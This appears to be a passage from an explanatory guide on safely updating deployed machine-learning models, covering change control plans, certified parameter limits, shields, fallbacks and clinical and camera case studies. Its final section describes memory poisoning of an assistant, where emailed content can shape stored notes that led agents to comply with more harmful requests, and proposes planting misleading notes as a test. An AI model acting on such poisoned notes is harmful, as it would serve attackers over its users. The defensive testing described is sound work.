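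A fixed baseline needs more care when the population changes, because the owner has to compare versions on current cases, and the original may now perform much worse. If the original now scores 0.75 and the version in use scores 0.84, a replacement that scores 0.74 would pass a comparison with the original alone. It is safer to keep every approved version, run them all on the same current cases and compare the new one with whichever scores highest. A fixed minimum score is also useful, because all the versions could have become unfit for use.

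### Retraining on outcomes the model influenced

Approval tests can also fail because the labels are misleading. In the earlier readmission example, calls from nurses halved the return rate of high-risk patients from 40 to 20 per cent. Suppose that nurses call anyone with a predicted risk above 25 per cent, and that the hospital retrains the model after each round on that round's outcomes. For every 100 of these patients, this is what happens:

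| Round | Predicted risk | Do nurses call? | Patients who return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Yes | 20 |
| 2 | 20% | No | 40 |
| 3 | 40% | Yes | 20 |
| 4 | 20% | No | 40 |

An average of 30 patients return per round, compared with 20 if the hospital had locked the first model. Training on all past rounds together reduces the swings but doesn't remove the harm. The predicted risk then settles near the cut-off of 25 per cent, nurses call these patients in about three rounds out of four, and an average of 25 return per round.

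A human reviewer would probably approve the harmful version, because it fits the outcomes from round 1 perfectly. More data would only make the reviewer more confident.

The nurses need to know how likely a patient is to return if nobody calls. To estimate that, the hospital has to record who received a call and train the model to predict the outcome with and without a call. As with monitoring, this works only if some similar patients were not called.

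Human judgements can also carry a model's errors into its next version. Suppose a model misses ten tumours, and radiologists working without it would have found seven of them. If they trust the model and find only four, the other six enter the records as healthy scans. A model trained on those records learns to classify such tumours as healthy, and a test set made from the same records will count its misses as correct. An independent second reading of a random sample of scans, by someone who hasn't seen the model's answers, would help expose these errors.

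Researchers call the general problem performative prediction, because the prediction changes what it predicts. Behdin and colleagues say it deserves more study in applied reinforcement learning. The danger is greater with frequent updates, because outside evidence has less time to correct a mistake before the next version learns from it.

### Predetermined change control plans

A regulator approves a predetermined change control plan in advance. Under the FDA's guidance, the plan contains a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. For the readmission model, a plan might allow the manufacturer to correct the intercept and slope twice a year if it has at least 200 recorded readmissions. The protocol could require a comparison with every earlier version, separate results for men and women, and a way to restore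 the previous version within a day.

Such a plan works well for small corrections, because the manufacturer can state in advance which numbers may change. Refitting is harder to describe, and the evidence from lung transplants suggests that a plan should require a minimum number of outcomes before it happens. If a new treatment appears and the model needs it as an input, the manufacturer will probably have to go back to the regulator, since nobody could have described the treatment beforehand.

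In December 2022, the US Congress added a section to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act that allows the FDA to authorise these plans along with the devices they cover. The law also protects against bio-creep between products. To show that a new device is equivalent to an existing one, a company must compare it with the version the FDA originally cleared, not a version since changed under a plan.

The plans can also distinguish between updates for every customer and updates for one site. This could allow a chest X-ray model to be retrained for one hospital without changing it for the others. *Regulating AI Adaptation* reported in 2024 that the FDA's ordinary route for clearing devices did not allow retraining for individual sites.

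Figures on updates before the plans came into general use suggest that regulation was only one obstacle. Of the 416 devices in *Regulating AI Adaptation*, 101 had at least one reported update by July 2023, typically 17 months after the previous approval. The most common change, in 55 devices, was a new prediction task. Six devices reported retraining, and only three of those indicated how much data the manufacturer had used. Companies were evidently willing to go through a review to sell a new feature, but the researchers suggest that they had less financial reason to improve an existing model. A change control plan doesn't alter that incentive. The figures don't cover how manufacturers have used the plans since.

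The European Union's device regulation has no equivalent plan. Manufacturers must monitor their products after sale, and Atmaca and colleagues note that the independent bodies that certify devices carry out regular assessments and unannounced audits. But neither the monitoring nor the audits give a manufacturer advance permission for a series of updates.

Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system that continues to learn doesn't need a new assessment for changes that the provider defined in advance and that were part of the first assessment, because such changes don't count as a substantial modification. As of October 2026, these rules do not yet apply to medical devices. They also leave in place the device regulation's own requirements for changes, so a manufacturer with a plan approved in the United States may still have to wait for a review before releasing the same update in Europe.

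## Limiting a model that changes while it runs

A change control plan works because people can test each version before it is used on patients. A model that learns as it runs leaves no time for that, so its owner has to set the limits beforehand. The owner can restrict which parameters change or how far they move, check each output, or hand control to a system that doesn't learn.

### Adapting only a few parameters

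A model can fail badly even when only a few of its parameters change. Tent collapsed in the long tests even though it adjusts only the scales and shifts in a network's normalisation layers, and the clinic's adaptive thermometer rule failed in the flu outbreak by changing a single number, its cut-off.

Restricting how many parameters can change guarantees only that the others stay the same. This makes the old version easy to store and restore and leaves less to check, but it doesn't limit how much the outputs can change.

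Limiting how far the model can move gives more protection. Suppose the clinic lets its cut-off move only between 37.4 and 38.0 °C. As long as the sensor works, the rule can't miss more than 16 per cent of fevers or raise false alarms for more than 7 per cent of healthy visitors, however it adapts. In the flu outbreak, the cut-off would stop at 38.0 instead of rising to 38.24, so the clinic would miss 16 per cent of fevers instead of a third. But the limit can also block a change the clinic needs. If the sensor starts reading 0.8 °C too high, the right cut-off is 38.4, which the rule can't reach, so 16 per cent of healthy visitors set off the alarm.

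### Certifying a region in advance

In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues set a similar limit for every parameter of a small network at once:

1. The owner trains the network on the old task and chooses a minimum accuracy for it.
2. A program draws a box around the trained parameters by giving each one a lowest and a highest permitted value.
3. For a set of old cases, the program calculates the range of outputs that any parameters in the box could produce. The worst output in each range gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy.
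4. The program enlarges the box for as long as that minimum stays above the owner's requirement.
5. During later training, any parameter that leaves its permitted range goes back to the nearest end of it.

The third step uses interval arithmetic. If a parameter lies between 1.9 and 2.1 and the input is 3, their product lies between 5.7 and 6.3. The ranges this method produces always contain the true value, but they are often too wide. For example, if a later layer subtracts that product from itself, the result is always 0, but the method gives a range from −0.6 to 0.6 because it treats the two copies as unrelated. The excess width grows with each layer. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that in deep networks the early layers may have almost no room to change.

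The guarantee holds whatever data or training method the owner uses later, so even an attacker's data can't push accuracy on the old task below the minimum. However, the owner has only a sample of old cases and must leave a margin for chance. To promise an error rate of at most δ, with a probability β of being wrong, the worst-case error rate on N sample cases must be no higher than

δ − √(ln(1/β) / 2N).

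To promise with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate will be at most 10 per cent, the owner needs a worst-case error rate of 6.1 per cent or less on a sample of 1,000 cases, or 8.8 per cent or less on a sample of 10,000. The sample should contain no cases that the owner used to train the model or choose the box.

A certified region can be safe but too restrictive to be of much use. In one experiment, a network learned to recognise a pair of handwritten digits, then had to learn a second pair and tell all four apart. Inside an ordinary certified box, it got only 20 per cent of the second pair right. The researchers then used a sample of the second task's data to find which parameters needed room to change, and froze 82.5 per cent of all parameters. Accuracy on the second pair rose to 73 per cent. When they chose which parameters to freeze without data from the second task, the best result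 was 39 per cent. The method is therefore likely to help much less when the model's owner can't foresee the next change.

The researchers certified only one network as a whole, which had two small convolutional layers and one other layer. For photographs and text, they used large pre-trained models but changed and certified only a small classifier on top. The experiments don't show that the method could certify changes throughout a large language model.

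### SafeAdapt

An average accuracy is a weak promise for an agent that can do serious harm with one wrong move. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, extend the certified box to reinforcement learning and require a safe choice in every dangerous situation. Their main test is Frozen Lake, a game in which an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal without falling into holes. They train an agent on one lake, retrain it on another with holes in different places, and check whether it could still cross the first lake safely. SafeAdapt works like this:

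1. Somebody specifies which moves from each square could lead into a hole. They need to know which moves to forbid, but not everything about how the environment works.
2. A program lists every square that has at least one unsafe move, together with its safe moves. These squares are the safety-critical states.
3. The program looks for the largest box of parameters in which the agent's preferred move is safe in all of those squares.
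4. The agent trains on the new lake, and after each update the program returns any parameter that has left the box to its edge.

The agent's preferred move can switch abruptly, which makes it hard to optimise, so the third step uses the total probability of the safe moves instead. If a square has M safe moves, their total probability must exceed M/(1 + M). The most likely safe move then has a probability above 1/(1 + M), and the unsafe moves combined have a probability below 1/(1 + M), so the agent can't prefer an unsafe move.

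Two safe moves must have a total probability of at least two-thirds, because a simple majority wouldn't be enough. If their probabilities are 0.38 and 0.23 and an unsafe move has 0.39, the safe moves total 0.61, but the unsafe move is still the agent's top choice.

The table shows averages over ten runs. The middle column uses elastic weight consolidation, the penalty on moving important parameters described earlier.

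| Frozen Lake result | Ordinary retraining | Weighted penalty | SafeAdapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4, old lake: critical squares with a safe choice | 88% | 94% | 100% |
| 4 × 4, old lake: attempts without a fall | 10% | 60% | 100% |
| 4 × 4, new lake: goal reached | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 × 8, old lake: critical squares with a safe choice | 49% | 79% | 100% |
| 8 × 8, old lake: attempts without a fall | 0% | 12% | 100% |
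| 8 × 8, new lake: goal reached | 100% | 100% | 88% |

With the weighted penalty, the agent chose safely in 94 per cent of the critical squares on the small lake but avoided a fall in only 60 per cent of attempts. An unsafe choice in just one square can cause repeated falls if that square is on the agent's usual route. In a second game, where the agent collects apples and avoids poisoned ones, agents using the other two methods also made unsafe choices in some states, but their routes did not pass through those states.

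These systems are very small. The largest lake has 64 squares, and the agents' networks have two layers of 64 or 256 units. SafeAdapt also needs a complete list of the dangerous states. That list is easy to make for a grid but hard to make for images, because even a 100-pixel black-and-white image has about 10³⁰ possible versions.

The certificate also holds only if the agent always takes its preferred move. Reinforcement-learning agents usually learn by sometimes trying other moves, which the certificate doesn't cover, so it suits an agent that learns in a simulator between periods of use better than one that experiments while in use. The certificate also covers only the old lake. Anisimov and colleagues note that the box may contain no policy that reaches the goal on either lake.

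### Checking each output

An owner can also let the model change freely but check its actions. In reinforcement learning this is called shielding. A separate program blocks any action it classifies as unsafe and substitutes another. The check remains valid however much the model changes, because it does not depend on the model's parameters.

Anisimov and colleagues point out that a shield usually needs a simplified model of the environment, and that the shield may hide that the agent has forgotten how to behave safely. An owner should therefore record how often the shield intervenes, since a rising rate suggests that either the agent or its surroundings have changed.

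Suppose an adaptive model sets the dose for an insulin pump, and a fixed rule blocks more than 5 units in any hour. As long as the pump measures doses correctly, no patient can get more than that. But 5 units may still be unsafe for a patient who has skipped a meal, and the rule doesn't prevent doses that are too small. A more complex rule could take blood sugar into account, but if it used the same sensor as the model, a faulty sensor could cause errors in both.

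### Handing over to a fixed fallback

When a check fails, the system needs a fallback, such as an earlier locked version, a simple rule or a person. Later updates can't damage the fallback, but the owner is assuming that an alarm will come in time, that the handover is safe and that the fallback works in the new conditions.

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested a mild form of fallback on language models that choose an answer from a fixed list, such as a list of departments that could handle a customer's message. The model answers only if its estimated risk of error is below a threshold. After an alarm about changing data, it uses a stricter threshold and declines more cases. The system also undoes a training update unless the new version is significantly better on new data and loses no more than five points of accuracy on old data.

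The aim was to keep errors below 10 per cent of the cases the model answered. On shifted data, the system missed this target in 3 to 5 of 27 tests, while a standard alternative missed it in 9 to 14. Most of the improvement came from better risk estimates, and choosing the threshold according to how far the data had drifted made little difference. The researchers say no guarantee is possible for shifts the system hasn't seen.

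When a model handles customer messages, declining to answer is a good fallback because a person can reply later. But a self-driving car in fast traffic has to do something at every moment, and stopping may be dangerous.

### When the world changes faster than the model

All these limits can fail if conditions change too quickly. Suppose the taxi firm's model needs a higher number of minutes per kilometre each day because roadworks are spreading. The correct value rises by v a day, and each day's training closes a share k of the gap. The gap stops growing when training closes as much in a day as the roadworks add:

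k × gap = v, so gap = v/k.

If v is 0.05 and k is 0.1, the model ends up half a minute per kilometre behind, or five minutes on a ten-kilometre journey. If the firm can tolerate a gap of at most 0.3, it can't rely on this model once v exceeds 0.03.

Faster learning reduces the lag but makes the model follow random variation more closely. If the value estimated from one day's journeys has a standard deviation of s around the correct value, the model's value has a standard deviation of s√(k/(2 − k)). That is 0.23s when k is 0.1 and 0.58s when k is 0.5. Smaller updates reduce the effect of a bad batch of data but increase the lag.

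In *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, Tomashevskiy (2026) argues that an owner should treat a learning agent's ability to adapt in time as a safety condition. A situation can be unsafe because the agent adapts too slowly, even if it could eventually learn to handle it.

His method summarises recent conditions as a point in an abstract space and forecasts where that point will be ten steps later. The distance between the two, A, measures how much adaptation the agent will need. A second distance, C, comes from training records of changes after which the agent returned to an acceptable rate of violations within a set time. When A/C exceeds 1, the method lowers the highest risk it will accept:

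threshold = usual threshold − λ(A/C − 1).

Suppose the usual risk threshold is 0.3, λ is 0.2, and the forecast change is 1.5 times what the agent can handle. The threshold falls to 0.2, so a shield blocks an action with an estimated risk of 0.25 and substitutes the least risky action available. If no action passes, the agent takes a fixed, conservative one.

The method relies on a good forecast, and nobody can forecast a sudden sensor failure. Its formula for C is also too optimistic, because it uses only the changes from which the agent recovered. If the agent recovered from one large change in ten, that recovery could raise C, but the nine failures would not lower it.

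Tomashevskiy tested the idea on a simulated car merging into traffic, with ten runs for each version. The table shows the percentage of steps with a safety violation, such as a collision or a gap that was too small.

| Version | First 1,000 steps after a change | Worst 1,000 steps | 3,000 to 5,000 steps after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 6.9 | 8.4 | 7.0 |
| Extra training penalty for risk | 5.6 | 4.2 | 6.0 |
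| Shield | 5.1 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| Both | 4.4 | 5.4 | 4.0 |

The results are weak evidence for the argument about speed. The traffic had an even chance of changing at every step, so the 1,000 steps after one change contained about 500 others. The first column therefore can't show how the car recovers from a single change. The comparison also lacks a shield with a fixed threshold, which might have done as well. Tomashevskiy doesn't report in full how well the car performed its task, and a car could have few violations because it rarely merged.

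### The X-15

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before deep learning. The X-15, an American rocket plane that first flew in 1959, was one of the earliest aircraft with adaptive controls. Moving a control surface has much more effect in dense air than in thin air, so the controller varied its gain, which is how strongly it moves the surfaces in response to an error. The controller changed a few numbers by a fixed rule, so it was much simpler than a neural network that learns from data.

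On 15 November 1967, an X-15 broke up in flight and its pilot, Major Michael Adams, died. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls it the only aerospace flight accident in which crew died on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, a presentation for NASA by Barshi, Statler and Orr, gives the order of events. At 10:33:39 Adams reported that the controls seemed "squirrelly", and at 10:34:01 that he was in a spin. By 10:34:30 the aircraft had come out of the spin into an upside-down dive. Seven seconds later, the adaptive controller went into a limit cycle, an oscillation that its own corrections keep going. Its gain was too high, and the aircraft pitched more and more violently until it broke up.

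The limit cycle began 36 seconds after Adams reported the spin, so it can't have caused the spin. But the aircraft was at that point high enough for him to roll upright and pull out of the dive, and the limit cycle took away that chance to recover. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) trace the accident to interactions between the aircraft's systems and oversights in the design of the pilot's controls and displays, and examine why the controller behaved abnormally. The records don't support blaming the accident on adaptation alone or on the pilot alone.

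During the dive, conditions may have changed faster than the controller could follow. The aircraft was falling at about 800 metres per second, so the air density around it doubled roughly every six seconds. A gain that suited the top of the flight would quickly have become too high. The timeline doesn't show how fast the controller could have lowered its gain, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

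The accident does not show that a locked controller would have been safer either, because a fixed gain high enough for thin air would also have been too high at lower altitudes. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, note that people largely consider the programme a success apart from this flight. They reproduced the controller's behaviour in a detailed simulation and designed a replacement with a mathematical proof of stability. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010) describes a wider move towards adaptive controllers designed to be stable, after engineers learned hard lessons about trading stability for performance. Such proofs are about the equations that describe an aircraft, so they hold for a real aircraft only while those equations still fit it.

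### When the limit itself is out of date

Certified regions and shields have the same weakness. Suppose that on one square of a frozen lake, moving left leads into a hole and moving right is safe. Then the ice shifts, and the hole is on the right. If the agent's inputs don't show the change, every policy in the certified box still moves right and falls in. The certificate is still true of the old lake, but it now rules out moving left, which is the only safe move.

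The clinic's permitted range for its cut-off can fail in a way that is harder to notice. If the sensor starts reading 0.4 too low, the right cut-off is 37.2, but the rule can't go below 37.4, so it misses 7 per cent of fevers. A cut-off locked at 37.6 would miss 16 per cent. If half of the visitors then catch flu, the cut-off rises to 37.84, which is well inside the permitted range, and the clinic misses about a third of the fevers, twice the maximum that the range was supposed to guarantee.

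The owner can move the limit, but that changes the safety system and needs at least as much testing as a model update. If software moves the limit automatically, the owner has a second adaptive system to control. Checking the assumption behind the limit directly is often easier. The clinic's range relies on a working sensor, so staff could point the thermometer at an object of known temperature every morning and return to manual screening if the reading is wrong.

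## Choosing between locking and adapting: worked decisions

A clinic that checks its thermometer every morning has little reason to let its fever cut-off adapt, because the locked cut-off fails only when the thermometer is faulty. Most model owners can't decide from one check, but they can narrow the choice by answering five questions.

### Five questions, in order

1. How fast does performance decay? The owner can estimate this with a back-test. If the decline is too slow to matter over the model's planned life, locking is the better choice. A steady decline favours new versions on a schedule. If similar models have stayed accurate for years and then failed suddenly, monitoring and a fallback are worth more than a schedule. The back-test should use the kinds of case the model really receives, because retraining gains little if the errors are mostly in cases nobody submits, as *Cost-Effective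 Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) points out.
2. How soon do trustworthy labels arrive? If they arrive within hours, gated updates are practical, and continuous learning may be. If they take months, the owner can release only occasional versions. If they never arrive, the owner should lock the model and consider paying for some. A label can also mislead if the prediction changed the outcome. According to *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020), ordinary retraining suits a score that only tells people what to expect, but not one that guides treatment.
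3. Who can influence the data? If strangers can, the owner should lock the model or retrain on a schedule that leaves time to inspect the data. If only trusted staff can, this is not a reason to lock.
4. Can the owner fully re-test each version before use? If so, gated updates are reasonable. If not, the owner should lock the model or confine its changes to a tested range. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* proposes validating the updating system instead of each revision. As noted earlier, that would need evidence from many separate sites.
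5. What happens if the model is withdrawn? If people can do the job nearly as well without it, the owner can stop using it at the first serious doubt. If they can't, the owner needs a tested fallback before choosing any of the other options.

The decision depends first on how much the model's performance has decayed, because an update isn't worth its risks if there is little to fix. The next consideration is whether labels are available, since without them nobody can tell whether an update helped.

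Behdin and colleagues offer owners a shorter test. They ask whether feedback continues after deployment, whether performance falls without intervention, and whether periodic retraining is costly, slow or insufficient. If all three answers are yes, they say, a fixed policy will perform worse than one that adapts. That is probably right, but the test doesn't cover whether the feedback is reliable. A video site could answer yes to all three questions even if bots supplied half of its clicks. The test also doesn't cover what happens if the learner has to be switched off.

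### Comparing the expected errors

Suppose a locked model makes 1,000 decisions a month for 24 months, and its error rate rises by 0.1 percentage points a month. These numbers are invented. After 24 months, the error rate is 2.4 points higher. The average increase over the period is 1.2 points, which adds 288 errors across 24,000 decisions.

If the owner updates the model every six months and each update restores the original error rate, the average rise is only 0.3 points, or 72 extra errors. Suppose each of the three updates also has a 10 per cent chance of a fault that adds 5 points for two months. A faulty update causes 100 errors, so the three updates add 30 on average. The expected total is 102 extra errors, well below the 288 for the locked model.

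Updating would still result in fewer errors than locking if the model decayed much more slowly. When the error rate rises by 0.1 points a month, updating avoids 216 errors, and faults are expected to cause 30. The two would be equal if the error rate rose by about 0.014 points a month. If staff take six months to discover a fault, the expected errors from faults rise to 90 and the threshold rises to about 0.042 points a month.

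For k equally spaced updates over T months, updating has fewer expected errors when

g > 2(k + 1)qsm / T².

Here g is the monthly rise in the error rate, q is the chance that an update is faulty, s is the number of points a fault adds, and m is the number of months it lasts. The number of decisions cancels out. The threshold rises with k because each further update removes less decay than the one before but carries the same risk of a fault. The table shows this for a rise of 0.1 points a month, assuming that a fault lasts two months even if another update comes in the meantime.

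| Updates | Extra errors from decay | Expected errors from faults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 288 | 0 | 288 |
| Every year | 144 | 10 | 154 |
| Every six months | 72 | 30 | 102 |
| Every three months | 36 | 70 | 106 |
| Every month | 12 | 225 | 237 |

Updating can have a better expected total than locking and still carry a large risk of doing worse. With six-monthly updates and faults that last two months, updating does worse only if all three updates are faulty, a chance of one in 1,000. If faults last six months, a single faulty update is enough, and the chance of at least one is 27 per cent. An owner who can't tolerate that risk could reasonably lock the model, even though updating still has the better expected total.

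Retraining also costs money. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, add this to the cost of errors:

total cost = eN × (α × number of retrains + sum of the error rates in each period).

Here e is the cost of one error, N is the number of decisions per period, and α is the cost of one retrain divided by eN. If a retrain costs as much as 50 errors, three retrains raise the total for six-monthly updates by 150, from 102 to 252. This is still slightly below 288. The threshold for decay rises to about 0.083.

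They also prove that the best number of retrains over T periods is at most T − √(α/L). L is the largest difference in error rate, on the same data, between models trained in consecutive periods. If the result is below 1, the owner shouldn't retrain. In the example L is 0.001, so a retrain that costs as much as 600 errors is never worthwhile. A result above 1 doesn't show that retraining is worthwhile. At a cost of 300 errors the formula allows up to six retrains, but even the best-timed single retrain would avoid only 144 errors.

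### When average error falls but severe errors rise

These comparisons count every error equally. Suppose an update reduces ordinary errors from 50 to 40 per 1,000 decisions but raises severe ones, such as a missed cancer, from 0.1 to 0.3. Over 24,000 decisions, it prevents 240 ordinary errors and causes about five additional severe ones. The update is worse if one severe error does more harm than 50 ordinary ones.

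A normal approval test would probably miss the change. On 1,000 cases, the chance of no severe errors is 90 per cent for the old version and 74 per cent for the new one. The owner needs a separate test of cases where a severe error is possible.

Some owners won't accept more severe errors in exchange for any reduction in ordinary ones. *High Time for Pathology AI* (Yousef, Attia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a 100-point scorecard for deciding whether a laboratory is ready to use an AI tool, in which a high total can't make up for failing a critical requirement. Nobody has formally validated the scorecard, but the same rule makes sense for updates. The owner sets a limit on severe errors, rejects any version that exceeds it, and compares average error only among the versions that remain. If staff can recognise the dangerous cases in advance, they could send those to the old version and the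 rest to the new one.

### Stopping use

The locked model and the updated one should both have to do better than using no model. Suppose staff handle 1,000 cases a month and make errors in 8 per cent of them without a model, while a locked model starts at 6 per cent and gets worse by 0.1 percentage points a month. It becomes worse than the staff after 20 months. Keeping it for another four months causes only about eight extra errors, so the exact stopping date hardly matters when decay is slow. But if a change in hospital codes suddenly raises its error rate to 15 per cent, it causes 70 extra errors a month. The owner should set a stopping threshold before that happens.

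Stopping use of a tool may be the only safe choice for a while. Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024), in *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools*, note that owners can't correct for some changes until they have enough data from the new conditions. They add that maintenance has long relied on complaints from users, so patients may already have been at risk by the time anyone acts. Yousef and colleagues recommend suspending a tool when safety is threatened and retraining it only after investigating the cause. If a laboratory's data feed has broken, for example, a retrained model would learn from the broken data.

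Some models should be withdrawn even if there is no evidence that their performance has decayed. *From Algorithm to Bedside* describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals used. When researchers tested it at a large academic centre, its AUROC was 0.63, it missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis, and it raised alerts in 18 per cent of hospital stays. If 7 per cent of all patients in the test had sepsis, only about one alert in eight was right. Locking or recalibrating such a model would not improve how well it ranks patients by risk.

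Good measured accuracy isn't enough to justify keeping a model either. Suppose doctors give less treatment to patients whom a model expects to die. More of those patients then die, which makes the model look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* analyses when this can happen, and finds that a fall in a model's ability to rank patients by risk may be a sign that it is helping them. An owner should therefore also compare patients' outcomes with and without the model.

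### A hospital risk score with outcomes a year late

Scotland's SPARRA score predicts who will have an emergency hospital admission in the next 12 months, so that family doctors can offer extra care. Version 3 ran from 2013 to 2023 without an update. In *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024) tested whether its successor could also be left unchanged. They trained a model once, with a cut-off date of May 2014, and used it at five later dates up to May 2017, and its performance did not fall significantly.

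The model was locked, but the health service recalculates each person's score every month. Liley and colleagues found that scores calculated once and never updated gradually lost accuracy.

The other answers also favour locking. Outcomes are known only after a year, so a faulty update could stay in use for at least that long. Outsiders have little influence over the records. The health service can test each new version on past data, and doctors could still rely on their own judgement if it withdrew the score. It should therefore keep the model locked, recalculate the scores every month, and have people approve a new version when it is clearly better.

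Version 4 met that standard. Among the 50,000 people it rated most at risk, about 4,000 more were later admitted than among the 50,000 that version 3 rated most at risk. Liley and colleagues credit better methods and more detailed inputs. Keeping a model locked can therefore mean missing out on a better one, even when the locked model doesn't decay.

The strongest objection to this choice is that successful treatment can make a good model look worse. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, keeping a model's true performance constant while its alerts led to more treatment. When the treatment rate had risen by 16 percentage points, measured sensitivity was about 40 per cent too low. They warn that an owner could respond by updating or even abandoning a model that works.

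They also show that one measure, the share of patients without an alert who stay free of the outcome, is unaffected as long as predictions change treatment only through alerts. In the earlier readmission example, 5 per cent of low-risk patients return whether or not nurses call the high-risk ones, so the calls couldn't explain a rise to 8 per cent. The check is less reliable for SPARRA, because doctors can see a score for everyone and may act on a moderate one.

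The same effect makes it risky to train a new version on recent outcomes. Liley and colleagues suggest showing doctors whichever is higher, the old score or the new one. In the readmission example, that would keep the prediction at 40 per cent after the retrained model lowered it to 20, so the nurses would keep calling. But the highest score can never fall as versions are added, so repeating this at every update would increasingly overestimate risk.

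The alternative is to give no score to a random group of patients and train the next version on them. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, work out how large this group should be. Suppose that each patient without a score costs 0.01 extra admissions on average, and that a model trained on n such patients costs each scored patient 1/n extra admissions through its errors. With 100,000 scored patients, the total is

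0.01n + 100,000/n.

The best size for the holdout group, about 3,200 patients, results in 63 extra admissions, compared with 110 for a group of 1,000 or 10,000. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that it can be unethical not to hold patients out, because otherwise everyone gets an inaccurate score. Ansari and colleagues worry about denying patients a tool that has become part of standard care. The case for holding patients out depends on the true risks drifting substantially. SPARRA's back-test showed no sign of such drift over three years, so there is not yet a good reason to hold patients out there.

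A sudden change in care could reverse the decision to keep the model locked, and the back-test ended before Covid, so it didn't cover that disruption. The health service wouldn't have to wait a full year for a warning, because among people who were admitted, those with higher scores tended to be admitted sooner. If admissions in the first three months were far above or below the usual number, it could suspend the score or correct its average while it waited for the full year's outcomes.

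### An outdoor camera without labels

Pictures from a wildlife camera have no labels until somebody looks at them. The camera's surroundings change with the seasons, and many pictures in a row of the same species can mislead an adapting model. Few people have a reason to attack the model, but nobody can test a new version without labels. If the owner withdraws the model, ecologists have to sort the pictures by hand, which is slow but rarely dangerous. The best choice is to lock the model and pay someone to label a sample of pictures each season.

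Even with labels, a careless update can be worse than no update. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, studied models at 546 fixed cameras. They updated each model on all the labelled pictures so far and tested it on pictures from the next period, usually a month. In a comparison of 20 cameras, counting every species equally, accuracy averaged 75.8 per cent without adaptation and 53.2 per cent after ordinary retraining, which made the model worse at all 20.

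The researchers blame the small number of pictures of some species, and changes in animals and backgrounds from one period to the next. A more careful method, which changed fewer parameters and gave more weight to rare species, averaged 82.2 per cent. It raised accuracy by about 19 points on average at the five cameras where the unadapted model was weakest, but lowered it by 1.5 points at the five where it was strongest. An owner with many cameras should therefore measure the model's accuracy at each one and update only where it does badly. A random sample of 200 labelled pictures gives accuracy to within about six points. Such a sample will contain few rare animals, so the owner should also check the pictures that the model assigns to rare species.

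The strongest objection to locking is that a locked model can be nearly useless in bad conditions, which is when adaptation without labels helps most. In the 75-condition experiment by Guha Majumdar and Saha, Tent gained 28 points on average on noisy images. But it gained only 5 on weather and lighting effects such as snow, frost and fog, which are more common in outdoor camera images. Severe noise may also mean the sensor needs replacing.

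Speed matters if the camera has to respond at once, for example to warn drivers about deer. *Tempora* (2026) points out that in most tests the next batch arrives only after a method has finished adapting, whereas real inputs keep coming. Suppose a batch arrives every second and an adapting model needs 1.5 seconds to process it. The model misses a third of the batches. If it is 80 per cent accurate on the rest, it gets 53 per cent of all pictures right, fewer than a locked model that keeps up and is 70 per cent accurate.

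The decision would change if an adapted copy repeatedly beat the locked one on labelled samples from several seasons, including samples of rare species. The owner should still reset the copy regularly, because such methods often collapsed in long tests.

### An assistant with fixed parameters and a growing memory

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant built on a language model whose parameters never change. The assistant saves notes after each task and consults them later. Behdin and colleagues accept that learning from context can in principle count as continual learning, but they say it is unclear whether a limited context gives an agent enough information to work out which of its past actions led to a good result.

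Without memory, the assistant couldn't learn about a new expenses policy and would soon be out of date. Users correct it quickly, but their approval is weak evidence that an answer was safe. Anyone who can send an email that the assistant reads may be able to influence its notes. The company can test one shared memory before each release, but not 10,000 personal ones. It can easily undo the adaptation by clearing the memory.

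The company should let the assistant save simple facts for one user, such as a preferred meeting time, without review. It should treat shared notes and instructions on how to do tasks as gated updates, because such notes made agents comply with more harmful requests in the experiments described earlier. Before each release, it can run the same dangerous requests with the new memory, the old memory and no memory. Because the parameters are fixed, any consistent difference must come from the notes. Behdin and colleagues recommend introducing changes during development to expose weaknesses, which the company could do by planting misleading notes.

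The strongest objection is that such a test can cover only a tiny part of what the assistant might do. An assistant that retrieves three notes at a time from a memory of 1,000 could retrieve about 166 million different combinations, and a harmful one may not appear until months after release. The company therefore also needs fixed limits on actions that apply whatever the notes contain, such as requiring a person to approve every payment.

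If long trials showed no difference in refusals or serious errors with and without the memory, the company could allow more notes without review. If refusals fell, it should restore the last version of the memory that passed, and if that didn't solve the problem, run the assistant without memory.
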